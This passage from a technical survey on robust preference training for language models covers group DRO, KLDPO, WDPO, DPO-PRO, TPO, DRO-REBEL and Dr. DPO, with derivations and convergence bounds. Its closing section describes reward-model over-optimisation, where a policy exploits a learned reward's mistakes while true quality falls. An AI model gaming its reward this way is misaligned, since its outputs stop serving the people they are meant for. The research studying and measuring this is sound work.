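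Wang and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour with a 7-billion-parameter model, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. They scored each policy by its lowest win rate against the reference model across the three qualities. Mixing scored 46.3% with a weak penalty and 53.1% with a strong one, compared with 44.6% and 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF. With the weak penalty, however, even the mixed policy lost to the reference model on helpfulness more often than it won.

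Although this method saves training, it requires keeping every component policy in memory during use, and adding a new preference means finding the weights again. The formula also applies to whole responses, so using it exactly would require summing the product over every possible response, which is infeasible. Multiplying the models' probabilities token by token gives only an approximation.

### Putting the group in the prompt

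Ramesh and colleagues write $x_g$ for a prompt that includes a description of the group, such as a question that begins by asking for the opinion of people in Nigeria. If $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$, their method solves

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{g}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)\;=\;\min_{\pi}\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_{g}\alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g),$$

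where the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The second form describes a game in which one player adjusts the policy to lower the loss and the other adjusts the weights to raise it. With $N$ comparisons in total and $N_g$ from group $g$, each round of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply the weight of that comparison's group by $\exp(\eta_\alpha \ell N/N_g)$, where $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights to sum to one.
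3. Take a gradient step on the policy's loss for that comparison, scaled by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size. In the earlier case, the majority supplies 90% of the comparisons, with a loss of 0.2 on each, and the minority supplies 10%, with a loss of 1.0 on each. Suppose both groups start with a weight of 0.5 and $\eta_\alpha=0.1$. In ten typical draws, nine majority comparisons multiply the majority's weight by 1.22 in total, and one minority comparison multiplies the minority's weight by 2.72. After rescaling, the minority's weight is 0.69. Without the correction, the majority's weight would have risen instead, because its comparisons are drawn more often.

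Gradual reweighting has an advantage over MaxMin-RLHF's rule of updating on one group at a time. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier group DRO algorithm, which picked the worst group at every step, was sometimes unstable. They replaced it with smooth weight updates, which also let them prove convergence. Ramesh and colleagues adapted these smooth updates to DPO.

Their convergence result requires a loss that is convex, bounded and limited in slope. It concerns the policy whose parameters are the average over all $T$ steps. The expected gap between this policy's largest group loss and the lowest achievable one is $O(T^{-1/2})$, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. Ramesh and colleagues give the full bound in an appendix:

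$$2\sqrt{\frac{10}{T}\cdot\frac{N}{\min_g N_g}\,\big(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+K B_\ell^2\ln K\big)}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, and $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are limits on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. If the smallest group's share falls from 10% to 1%, reaching the same bound takes ten times as many steps. Sampling the groups equally often would replace $N/\min_g N_g$ with $K$, which is never larger, but Ramesh and colleagues found that sampling in proportion to group size was more numerically stable.

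The conditions hold if training changes only the last layer of the network and the reference policy is uniform. They don't hold when training adjusts every layer, as in the paper's language-model experiment. The result also applies only to loss on the comparisons already collected, not to loss on new comparisons from the same groups.

### When the label removes the conflict

Ramesh and colleagues also ask what happens if the worst case enters at the policy step, as in MaxMin-RLHF, but with the group label in the prompt. The objective is then to maximise the lowest value of

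$$J_g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_g,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_g)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_g)\big)\big].$$

Let $\pi^*$ be the ordinary optimum, which maximises reward less the penalty for each prompt separately. The objective for group $g$ then becomes

$$J_g(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log Z(x_g)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_g)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x_g)\big)\big].$$

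The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$. Because every prompt carries its group's label, a single policy can equal $\pi^*$ for all groups at once. The ordinary optimum is therefore also a max-min optimum. Ramesh and colleagues use this in Proposition 2 (3.2 in the published version) to show that deriving the method from the robust or the ordinary policy step gives the same group loss. They conclude that adding robustness to the policy step alone brings no benefit.

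In the A/B example, a policy with access to the label can answer A to group 1 and B to group 2, giving them rewards of 1 and 0.2. No policy can give group 2 more than 0.2. A policy that answered A to group 1 only a fifth of the time would have the same minimum, so it would also be max-min optimal, even though group 1 would lose most of its reward and group 2 would gain nothing. The ordinary objective is therefore the better choice when the groups don't compete.

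The same reasoning extends to the preference loss. With unlimited data and a policy that can represent any response rule, each group's loss is lowest when the policy's implied choice rates match that group's. Given the label, the policy can match every group, so any positive group weights give the same result. Reweighting can then help only if a group has too few comparisons, if the model lacks the capacity to treat the groups separately, or if training stops before the model has fitted every group.

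These conditions are common in practice. Groups with separate prompts still share the network's parameters, and a short training run may fit the largest group first. In some of their simulations, Ramesh and colleagues give the policy features that do not depend on the group, which brings back the conflict that the label was meant to remove. They report that their method has no significant advantage over ordinary training when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

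The argument also requires the model to receive the correct group label each time someone uses it. Sagawa and colleagues' original group DRO needs labels only for the training data and never gives them to the finished model, so its groups compete as they do in MaxMin-RLHF. The groups also compete when a developer doesn't know which one a user belongs to.

### Hard groups and cautious policies

The group with the largest loss need not be the one with the lowest reward, or even one that the policy serves badly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, group 1 in the A/B example chooses A 73% of the time and group 2 chooses B 55% of the time. Because group 2's choices are close to evenly split, even a policy that predicts both groups' choice rates exactly has a loss of 0.69 on group 2, against 0.58 on group 1. The weights keep moving towards group 2 although the policy has nothing left to learn about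 it. A policy that predicts group 2's rate exactly but puts group 1's rate of choosing A at only 51% has the same largest loss as the policy that predicts both exactly.

The usual reply, that hard groups are the ones that need help, is true if a group is hard because it has little data or makes subtle distinctions, but a high loss does not show whether either is the cause. One remedy is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss achievable for that group. This turns the objective into a form of regret, but the developer then has to estimate that lowest loss. A lower loss also does not guarantee more accurate rewards. In some of Ramesh and colleagues' simulations, their method applied to Identity Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, reached a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training but made larger errors in reward for the worst group.

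A second objection is that worst-case training sacrifices too much. Ramesh and colleagues accept that it often improves the worst group at the expense of the average or the best group, and offer a blend controlled by a trade-off parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)+\chi\max_g\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g).$$

The weights $\mu_g$ are fixed in advance and could be the population shares. The blend is equivalent to worst-case training with a smaller ambiguity set, in which group $g$'s weight cannot fall below $(1-\chi)\mu_g$. With shares of 95% and 5% and $\chi=0.2$, the minority's weight can range from 4% to 24%. The blend also helps with noisy groups, because the policy is still partly trained to predict group 1 well whenever $\chi$ is below 1.

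Ramesh and colleagues leave the tuning of $\chi$ to future work, and it may be difficult. If the same blend is applied to the rewards in the A/B example, with 95/5 shares and no penalty, the best policy always answers A when $\chi$ is below about 0.82 and answers A one time in six when $\chi$ is above that value. Adjusting $\chi$ would not produce a policy between these two, although a Kullback–Leibler penalty would smooth the jump.

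### Networks that fit every comparison

Worst-case training can also fail because the network is too flexible. Sagawa and colleagues studied classification tasks in which a shortcut works for most examples. In their Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and the smallest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are a misleading clue to contradiction.

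With standard settings, large networks classified almost every training example correctly, including those in the smallest groups, with or without group DRO. If every group's training loss is close to zero, there is almost no worst-case loss left to reduce. But accuracy on new examples from the worst group could be very low. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a much stronger penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early.

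| Dataset | Training | Ordinary objective: worst-group test accuracy | Group DRO: worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong parameter penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong parameter penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
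| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularisation (limiting how closely a model can fit its training data) made group DRO much better. On the two image tasks, it made ordinary training worse for the smallest groups, because a network that cannot fit everything stops fitting the rare cases first. The drop in average accuracy was small, about one to three percentage points with early stopping. Waterbirds is a partial exception to the paper's general finding, since group DRO was already 17 points ahead there under standard settings. The stronger parameter penalty did not help on MultiNLI, so the right kind of regularisation depends on the task.

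Small groups still tend to have a wider gap between training and test performance. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. On Waterbirds with the strong parameter penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler alternative is to give each group a fixed weight, usually the inverse of its size. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed weights give the solution that minimises the largest group loss, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, there may be no such weights. In their counterexample, the best achievable largest loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting gives 1.0. Inverse-size weights came close to group DRO on Waterbirds, but on MultiNLI their worst-group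 accuracy was 64.8%, slightly lower than with ordinary training.

Preference training can fail in the same way, particularly when the prompt includes a group label. A large model can then memorise each group's comparisons even where the groups disagree, so every group's loss approaches zero. Without the label, if two people choose opposite responses to the same prompt, the average loss on their comparisons can't fall below 0.69. Including the label therefore removes the conflict between groups but makes regularisation more important.

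Identity Preference Optimization addresses part of this problem. The DPO loss on a comparison approaches zero only as the margin grows without limit, so one-sided labels push the policy towards extreme probabilities. Identity Preference Optimization instead uses a squared loss that pulls the margin towards ½, which guards against overconfidence. But a flexible network can still reach this target on every training comparison and predict new ones badly.

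Group DRO protects even a well-regularised model only against changes in the mix of the named groups. *TPO* (2026) points out that it treats the distribution within each group as fixed. Reweighting countries therefore cannot represent a change in prompts or preferences within one country. It also cannot single out a badly served subgroup whose losses are averaged with the rest of its country's. *TPO* proposes an ambiguity set that also allows prompts and preferences to shift within each group.

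## Worst-case training over nearby preference data

Group methods protect only the groups recorded in the data. Several other methods need no group labels and instead train for the worst case among all distributions close to the training data. They differ in what counts as close: some let whole comparisons become more or less common, some let the text of a prompt change, and some let only people's choices change. A method built for one of these shifts may give little protection against another.

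### Exponential weights from a Kullback–Leibler ball

KLDPO, by Xu and colleagues, minimises the largest DPO loss over a Kullback–Leibler ball around the dataset. The ball covers whole labelled comparisons, so prompts, responses and preferences may all shift, but only through reweighting of comparisons already in the data. If the $n$ comparisons have losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, the worst case is a set of weights $q_i$ that solves

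$$\max_q\;\sum_i q_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)\le\rho,\qquad \sum_i q_i=1.$$

Finding $n$ weights at every training step looks expensive, but duality reduces the problem to finding one number. Attach a price $\tau$ to the divergence limit and a price $\mu$ to the requirement that the weights sum to one:

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\tau\Big(\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)-\rho\Big)-\mu\Big(\sum_i q_i-1\Big).$$

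Setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ to zero gives $\ell_i-\tau(\log(nq_i)+1)-\mu=0$. So $\log q_i$ equals $\ell_i/\tau$ plus a constant that is the same for every comparison, and since the weights sum to one,

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

Putting these weights back into the expression leaves a function of $\tau$ alone. The original problem is concave in the weights, so the smallest value of this function equals the worst-case loss exactly:

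$$\min_{\tau>0}\;\Big\{\tau\rho+\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big)\Big\}.$$

Each training step then computes the losses in a batch, turns them into weights and updates the model using the weighted gradient. In the earlier example, 90% of comparisons have a loss of 0.2 and 10% have a loss of 1.0. With $\tau=1$, the minority's share of the weight rises from 10% to 20%. With $\tau=0.36$ it rises to about 50%, and with $\tau=0.1$ to 99.7%.

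In theory, a developer chooses $\rho$ and solves for $\tau$. KLDPO fixes $\tau$ instead, which is simpler, but the radius then changes during training. If the policy later brings every loss to 0.5, the same $\tau$ gives every comparison equal weight, which corresponds to a radius of zero. Training also depends heavily on the choice of $\tau$. Xu and colleagues used values between 0.5 and 1 in one experiment but 0.005 with some larger models. At 0.005, a comparison whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so each step trains almost entirely on the worst-predicted comparisons in the batch.

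*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies the same duality inside responses. Its method, DRTO, cuts each response into at most eight spans, at tokens to which the model gave a probability below 5%, and reweights the spans by their loss from proximal policy optimisation. At the start of each update, a span's loss is high if it turned out worse than the model's usual behaviour, so bad spans gain weight. This is a sensible way to train a model that goes wrong halfway through a calculation, and Jin and colleagues tested it on mathematics and coding. But DRTO guards against a shift in the mix of passages the model writes, not against a change in what users want, and the theorem covers only reweightings within a single batch.

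DRTO also has a chi-squared version. If $P$ is the original distribution, $Q$ the shifted one and $\bar\ell$ the average loss under $P$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\bar\ell=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\Big(\frac{Q}{P}-1\Big)(\ell-\bar\ell)\Big]\le\sqrt{\rho}\;\mathrm{sd}_P(\ell).$$

Training therefore minimises the average loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation of the losses. In the 90/10 example, the average is 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.24. A radius of 0.11 gives 0.36 and a radius of 9 gives 1.00, both equal to the exact worst cases found earlier. For radii above 9, the formula's value exceeds 1 and keeps rising, even though no comparison has a loss above 1.

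### Moving the data instead of reweighting it

Xu and colleagues' other method, WDPO, uses a Wasserstein ball, which lets the data points themselves move. Suppose comparison $i$ moves by a small vector $\delta_i$ in some numerical representation. Its loss changes by about $\nabla_z\ell_i\cdot\delta_i$. If the root-mean-square distance moved is at most $\rho$, the average loss can rise by at most about

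$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell_i\|^2}.$$

WDPO adds this penalty to the ordinary DPO loss. The penalty favours policies whose margins hardly change when a comparison changes slightly. Text is discrete, so computing the gradient requires representing it numerically, for example with the network's word vectors. Two prompts are then close if their vectors are close, though a person may judge their similarity differently.

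The approximation is reliable only for small shifts in the data distribution. Xu and colleagues take it from a theorem in which the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. A shrinking radius suits sampling error but not a change in the user population. In practice they tune the penalty strength, using values from 0.005 to 100, so it is hard to say over what radius a trained model is protected.

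### Shifts in the prompts

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, aim to protect against changes in the prompts. They optimise for the worst case within a total variation ball, separately for the reward model, for the policy step of RLHF and for DPO.

The worst reweighting in a total variation ball of radius $\rho$ moves weight $\rho$ from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the single comparison with the highest. In a batch of ten with $\rho=0.2$, the worst-predicted comparison goes from 10% of the weight to 30%, and the two best-predicted comparisons drop out. At $\rho=0.9$, only the worst-predicted comparison is left. A single wrong label can therefore dominate a training step, which may help explain why the average accuracy of Mandal and colleagues' smaller reward model rose slightly up to a radius of 0.2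 and then fell by more than ten points at 0.4.

The ball for the reward model contains reweightings of whole comparisons. It therefore covers changes in the mix of annotators as well as prompts, even though the stated aim is robustness to changes in prompts.

Optimising for the worst case in the policy step often changes nothing, for the reason Ramesh and colleagues gave about group labels. The ordinary optimum is already the best policy for each prompt, so it is also the best for the worst mix of prompts. The robust step can help only if the policy cannot treat prompts separately or training stops early.

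The theorems assume a *log-linear* policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a normalising constant. For such policies, robust DPO comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case loss after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, each on a batch of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. Robust reward training has the same guarantee if rewards are linear in fixed features.

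The theorem for the policy step gives a faster rate, about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps on batches of about $1/\varepsilon^4$ prompts, but it assumes that every prompt in a batch keeps some minimum weight in the worst case. Once $\rho$ reaches $1/n$ for a batch of $n$, the prompt with the best outcome loses all its weight, unless several tie. The radii in the experiments start at 0.1, so the assumption fails for any batch of ten or more. The experiments also use proximal policy optimisation instead of natural policy gradient, the algorithm in the theorem.

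### Changes in people's choices only

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that a ball around the joint distribution lets the worst case concentrate on prompts and responses that hardly ever occur. They argue that uncertainty about prompts and responses shrinks as developers collect more data, whereas uncertainty about preferences persists. More data does reduce uncertainty about the prompts a developer samples today, but not about those a different population would write.

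Their method, DPO-PRO, leaves prompts and responses alone. For each pair of responses A and B, it starts from an estimate $q$ of the share of people who prefer A, and allows any share $p$ with

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho.$$

The expected loss is linear in $p$, so the worst case lies at one end of this interval. If the policy currently favours A, the worst share is $q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, or zero if that is negative. If the policy favours B, the worst share is $q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, up to a limit of one. With $\rho=0.1$ and 80% of people preferring A, a policy that favours A trains as if only 67% did. For a 60/40 split, the interval runs from 45% to 75%, which includes an even split, so training treats it as a tie.

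DPO-PRO takes little compute and, unlike WDPO, needs no approximation. But it needs several judgements of each pair, or a graded score from a reward model or another language model. With one label per pair, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the interval has no width and DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO. On data like InstructGPT's, where most comparisons have a single label, DPO-PRO would add nothing to plain DPO unless the developer first softened the labels, for instance by replacing 1 with 0.9.

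TPO, which allows shifts at three levels, can start from single labels. At its preference level, it allows each recorded label to be wrong with probability up to $\rho$. Write the DPO loss at margin $m$ as $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$. If the label flips with probability $t$, the expected loss is

$$(1-t)\,\ell(m)+t\,\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+t\,\big[\ell(-m)-\ell(m)\big].$$

The bracket is simpler than it looks. Since $1+e^{m}=e^{m}(1+e^{-m})$,

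$$\ell(-m)-\ell(m)=\log\frac{1+e^{m}}{1+e^{-m}}=m,$$

so the expected loss is $\ell(m)+tm$. When the margin is positive, the worst flip probability is the largest one allowed, $\rho$. When the margin is negative, the policy already disagrees with the label and a flip would only help it, so the worst probability is zero. The robust loss is therefore

$$\ell(m)+\rho\,\max(m,0).$$

For positive margins, its slope is $\rho-\sigma(-m)$, or $\rho-1/(1+e^{m})$. The slope is zero at

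$$m^*=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

This target margin is 2.2 at $\rho=0.1$ and 4.6 at $\rho=0.01$, and it is zero once $\rho$ reaches one half. Plain DPO has no such target, since a larger margin always lowers its loss. At a margin of 2.2, the policy implies a 90% chance of the recorded choice, which matches a label error rate of 10%. The worst-case loss equals the plain DPO loss when the margin is negative and the label-smoothing loss when it is positive. Label smoothing is a common technique that replaces a label of 1 with $1-\rho$.

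### TPO's three levels

The full ambiguity set in *TPO* has a separate limit for each level:

- **Groups.** The group weights may move within a total variation ball around the groups' shares of the training data.
- **Prompts.** Within each group, the embeddings of the prompts (vectors that represent their text) may move within a Wasserstein ball.
- **Preferences.** Within each group, every label may flip with probability up to the group's own $\rho$.

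The pairs of responses stay as they are in the data. If $\omega_g$ is the weight of group $g$, the worst case splits into three nested maxima:

$$\max_{\omega}\;\sum_g\omega_g\;\max_{\text{prompts}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\text{flips}}\;\text{loss}\Big].$$

This works because the limits are independent, so a flip on one pair doesn't reduce how far other pairs, the prompts or the group weights can shift. The weights and probabilities in the formula are also never negative, so raising an inner loss can't lower the total. One can therefore solve the problem from the inside out, by finding the worst flips for each pair, then the worst prompts for each group, then the worst group weights. If all three shifts shared a single limit, more of one would leave less for the others, and the problem would not split this way.

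The 90/10 example shows how the levels combine. The majority's loss of 0.2 corresponds to a margin of 1.5, so a flip radius of 0.1 raises it to 0.35. The minority's loss of 1.0 corresponds to a negative margin, so flips can't raise it. If the shares can also move by 0.1, the worst-case loss is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.48, compared with 0.36 without the flips and 0.28 without either shift. Splitting the shift into levels is convenient but pessimistic, because the set includes cases where every group, prompt and label shifts in the most damaging direction at once.

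Training repeats three steps. The first moves each prompt's embedding slightly to increase the loss minus a penalty on the squared distance moved. The second raises the weights of groups with high losses, as in Group Robust Preference Optimization, but keeps the weights within the allowed ball. The third updates the policy. The first step is an approximation because training caps the distance each prompt can move, whereas a Wasserstein ball limits only the average squared distance and so allows a few prompts to move a long way.

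TPO still needs groups, which in the paper's tests of distribution shift came from a clustering algorithm that sorted prompts and responses by their embeddings. Because this algorithm groups conversations rather than people, a minority whose requests look like everyone else's would not form a cluster, and the group level would not protect it.

### How much data the guarantees need

Most of the theorems for these methods bound the distance between the parameters learned from $n$ comparisons and those that would minimise the worst-case loss with unlimited data. They do not establish whether any future population lies inside the ball. They also assume that policies are log-linear and that the response pairs, taken together, differ in every direction the features can represent. Formally, if $v$ is the difference between the two responses' features, the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]$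 must be at least some $\lambda>0$ under every distribution in the ball. This condition is harder to satisfy for a larger ball. With more than one feature, it fails if the ball is large enough to include a population consisting of a single repeated comparison.

Sahu and Wells (2025), in *DRO-REBEL*, use the same assumptions but a simpler loss. They build on REBEL, a method that takes the scores of a reward model $r$ and fits the policy to them by regression. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ and a current policy $\pi_t$, the loss is

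$$\Big(\frac1\eta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\Big]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. DRO-REBEL minimises the worst case of this squared error over a Wasserstein, Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared ball.

| Method | What the theorem bounds | Rate | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | Parameter error | $n^{-1/2}$ | None |
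| WDPO and KLDPO, Xu and colleagues' proof | Parameter error | $n^{-1/4}$ | Fixed |
| DRO-REBEL, first proof | Parameter error | $n^{-1/4}$ | Fixed |
| DRO-REBEL, WDPO and KLDPO, Sahu and Wells's second proof | Parameter error | $n^{-1/2}$ | Shrinks as $1/n$ (Wasserstein) or $1/n^2$ (Kullback–Leibler) |
| TPO | Parameter error | $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, for the smallest group's size | Fixed |
| Robust DPO, Mandal and colleagues | Excess worst-case loss | $N^{-1/4}$, for $N$ comparisons drawn in training | Fixed |

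Halving the error takes sixteen times as much data at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, but four times as much at $n^{-1/2}$. Xu and colleagues get the slower rate because their proof is indirect. They show that the worst-case loss measured on the sample is within about $n^{-1/2}$ of its true value. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the parameters' distance from that minimum, so a gap of $n^{-1/2}$ in loss allows a distance of $n^{-1/4}$ in parameters. For plain DPO they can analyse the gradient directly, which avoids this step.

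DRO-REBEL uses a squared error, which improves the constants in the error bounds. A logistic loss becomes nearly flat at large margins, so the bounds for WDPO and KLDPO contain the factor $\gamma=\beta^2e^{4\beta B}/(1+e^{4\beta B})^2$ in the denominator, where $B$ is the largest allowed length of the parameter vector. With $\beta=0.1$ and $B=10$, this factor is about 0.0002. A squared error has the same curvature everywhere, so $\gamma$ disappears, although the step size appears in the bound instead.

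The trade-off is that DRO-REBEL's squared error depends only on the reward model's scores, not on the annotators' labels. With a Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared ball, the worst case therefore only reweights prompts and responses whose scores are already fixed, so it cannot represent a change in anyone's preferences. If the reward model misjudges a minority's preferences, the policy will learn those misjudgements despite the robust training.

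Sahu and Wells then prove the faster rate, for their own method and for WDPO and KLDPO, by letting the radius shrink as the dataset grows. They acknowledge that the ball shrinks so quickly that it may not contain even the distribution that produced the data, and that the result behaves like ordinary training. With 10,000 comparisons and a constant of 1, the Kullback–Leibler radius would be $10^{-8}$. In a 90/10 population, that allows the minority's share to rise from 10% to about 10.004%. This shift is much smaller than the sampling error in that share, which is about 0.3 percentage points, so the theorem does not help a developer who is worried about new users.

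Covering the true distribution is even harder with a Wasserstein ball. Sahu and Wells note that in high dimensions the necessary radius shrinks only as $n^{-1/m}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $m$ is the number of dimensions the data effectively occupy. With $m = 50$, halving the radius would take $2^{50}$ times as much data. They recommend smoothed versions of the Wasserstein distance, which avoid this problem.

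They also conjecture that $n^{-1/4}$ is the best possible rate for a ball large enough to cover the true distribution. This looks too pessimistic for KLDPO as Xu and colleagues actually train it. With $\tau$ fixed, minimising $\tau\log\big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\big)$ is the same as minimising $\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, which is an ordinary average. Under the same assumptions, standard theory for averages gives a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ without shrinking the ball, though the constant grows exponentially as $\tau$ falls. The slow rate probably comes from the method of proof.

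The constants matter more than the rates. We can evaluate TPO's bound for a small case with $\beta=0.1$, 100-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1, parameter vectors of length at most 10, six groups and 95% confidence. Two such parameter vectors are at most 20 apart, but even with the best possible coverage, the bound falls below 20 only if the smallest group supplies more than about 90 million comparisons. The bound shows that the method converges, but doesn't usefully estimate the error on a real dataset.

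### When robustness to noise works against a minority

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, start from a different worry, that some of the recorded preferences are simply wrong. Their method, Dr. DPO, also reweights comparisons within a Kullback–Leibler ball. It minimises

$$-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\Big),$$

which gives comparison $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$. This is KLDPO's formula with the sign reversed, so Dr. DPO favours the comparisons with *low* losses. In Wu and colleagues' own example, one comparison has a loss of 0.1 and the other, whose label is wrong, has a loss of 1.0. With $\beta'=0.1$, their weights are about 2.0 and 0.0, where equal weighting would give each a weight of 1. KLDPO with $\tau=0.1$ would give them weights of 0.0 and 2.0.

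Wu and colleagues' objective maximises the likelihood of the labels over the ball, so the resulting distribution is the best case, although they call it the worst case. Their method belongs with the optimistic estimators that Kuhn and colleagues describe for data with outliers. The literature often overlooks this difference between best-case and worst-case training. Kim and colleagues, for example, describe Xu and colleagues' methods as extending Wu and colleagues' approach, although one of those methods, KLDPO, trains on the worst case.

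The difference also affects the guarantee. Wu and colleagues state that, for a large sample, the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss under a distribution in the ball. This holds for the distribution that the weights select, but it can't hold for every distribution in the ball, because the ball always contains the original data, whose average loss can be higher than the Dr. DPO loss. For example, if half the comparisons have a loss of 0.1 and half a loss of 1.0, the average loss is 0.55, while the Dr. DPO loss is 0.17.

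The methods also treat disagreement in very different ways. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefer A to B, and the policy is free to choose the rate $s$ at which it implies that people choose A. Plain DPO learns $s=p$. KLDPO minimises

$$p\,s^{-1/\tau}+(1-p)(1-s)^{-1/\tau},$$

which pulls $s$ towards one half. Dr. DPO maximises

$$p\,s^{1/\beta'}+(1-p)(1-s)^{1/\beta'}.$$

At the default setting, $\beta'=1$, this is linear in $s$, so any majority pushes $s$ to 1. With TPO's label flips, the learned rate is $(1-\rho)p$, or one half if neither side's share stays above one half after this reduction. The table gives the rates each method would learn with unlimited data.

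| Share preferring A | Plain DPO | KLDPO, $\tau=1$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | TPO's label flips, $\rho=0.1$ | Dr. DPO, $\beta'=2$ | Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 54% | 69% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 67% | 72% | 94% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 81% | 81% | 99% | 100% |

In the last row, if everybody prefers A and a tenth of the labels are mistakes, the right answer is 100%, and Dr. DPO recovers it while the worst-case methods move further away. But if a tenth of the annotators really prefer B, Dr. DPO has erased their preference. The labels are the same in both cases, so a weight formula that depends only on the loss can't distinguish them.

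This happens through the gradients during training. Plain DPO weights each comparison by $\sigma(-m)$, so a comparison with a margin of −3, which the policy gets badly wrong, has a weight of 0.95. Dr. DPO with $\beta'=1$ multiplies this weight by $\sigma(m)$, up to a common factor, which reduces it to 0.05, while a comparison with a margin of zero has a weight of 0.25. Once the policy has settled on the majority's view, the minority's comparisons therefore hardly affect it.

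Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO mainly by flipping labels at random, so most of the disagreement they added was error by construction. Dr. DPO also beat plain DPO on the original data, which they take as a sign that the original labels contain errors. That may be right, but their accuracy measure counts agreement with held-out labels, and a policy can score well by following the majority. Asking the same annotators to judge the same pairs again would give better evidence, because annotators seldom repeat a slip but usually repeat a preference.

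## Worst-case training over an uncertain reward

RLHF trains the policy on scores from a reward model, which only estimate what a population wants. The methods described so far vary the comparisons or the mix of people who made them. Another approach treats the reward as uncertain and trains the policy for the worst case over a set of plausible rewards, mainly to stop it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

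### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation happens when further training keeps raising the learned score while true quality falls. Measuring this with human judges is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in their place. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with the gold model, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The learned score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

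Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. When the researchers sampled $n$ responses and kept the one with the highest learned score, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the second $d$. The first curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d=a/b$, so going four times as far as the peak, measured by divergence, would cancel the whole gain.

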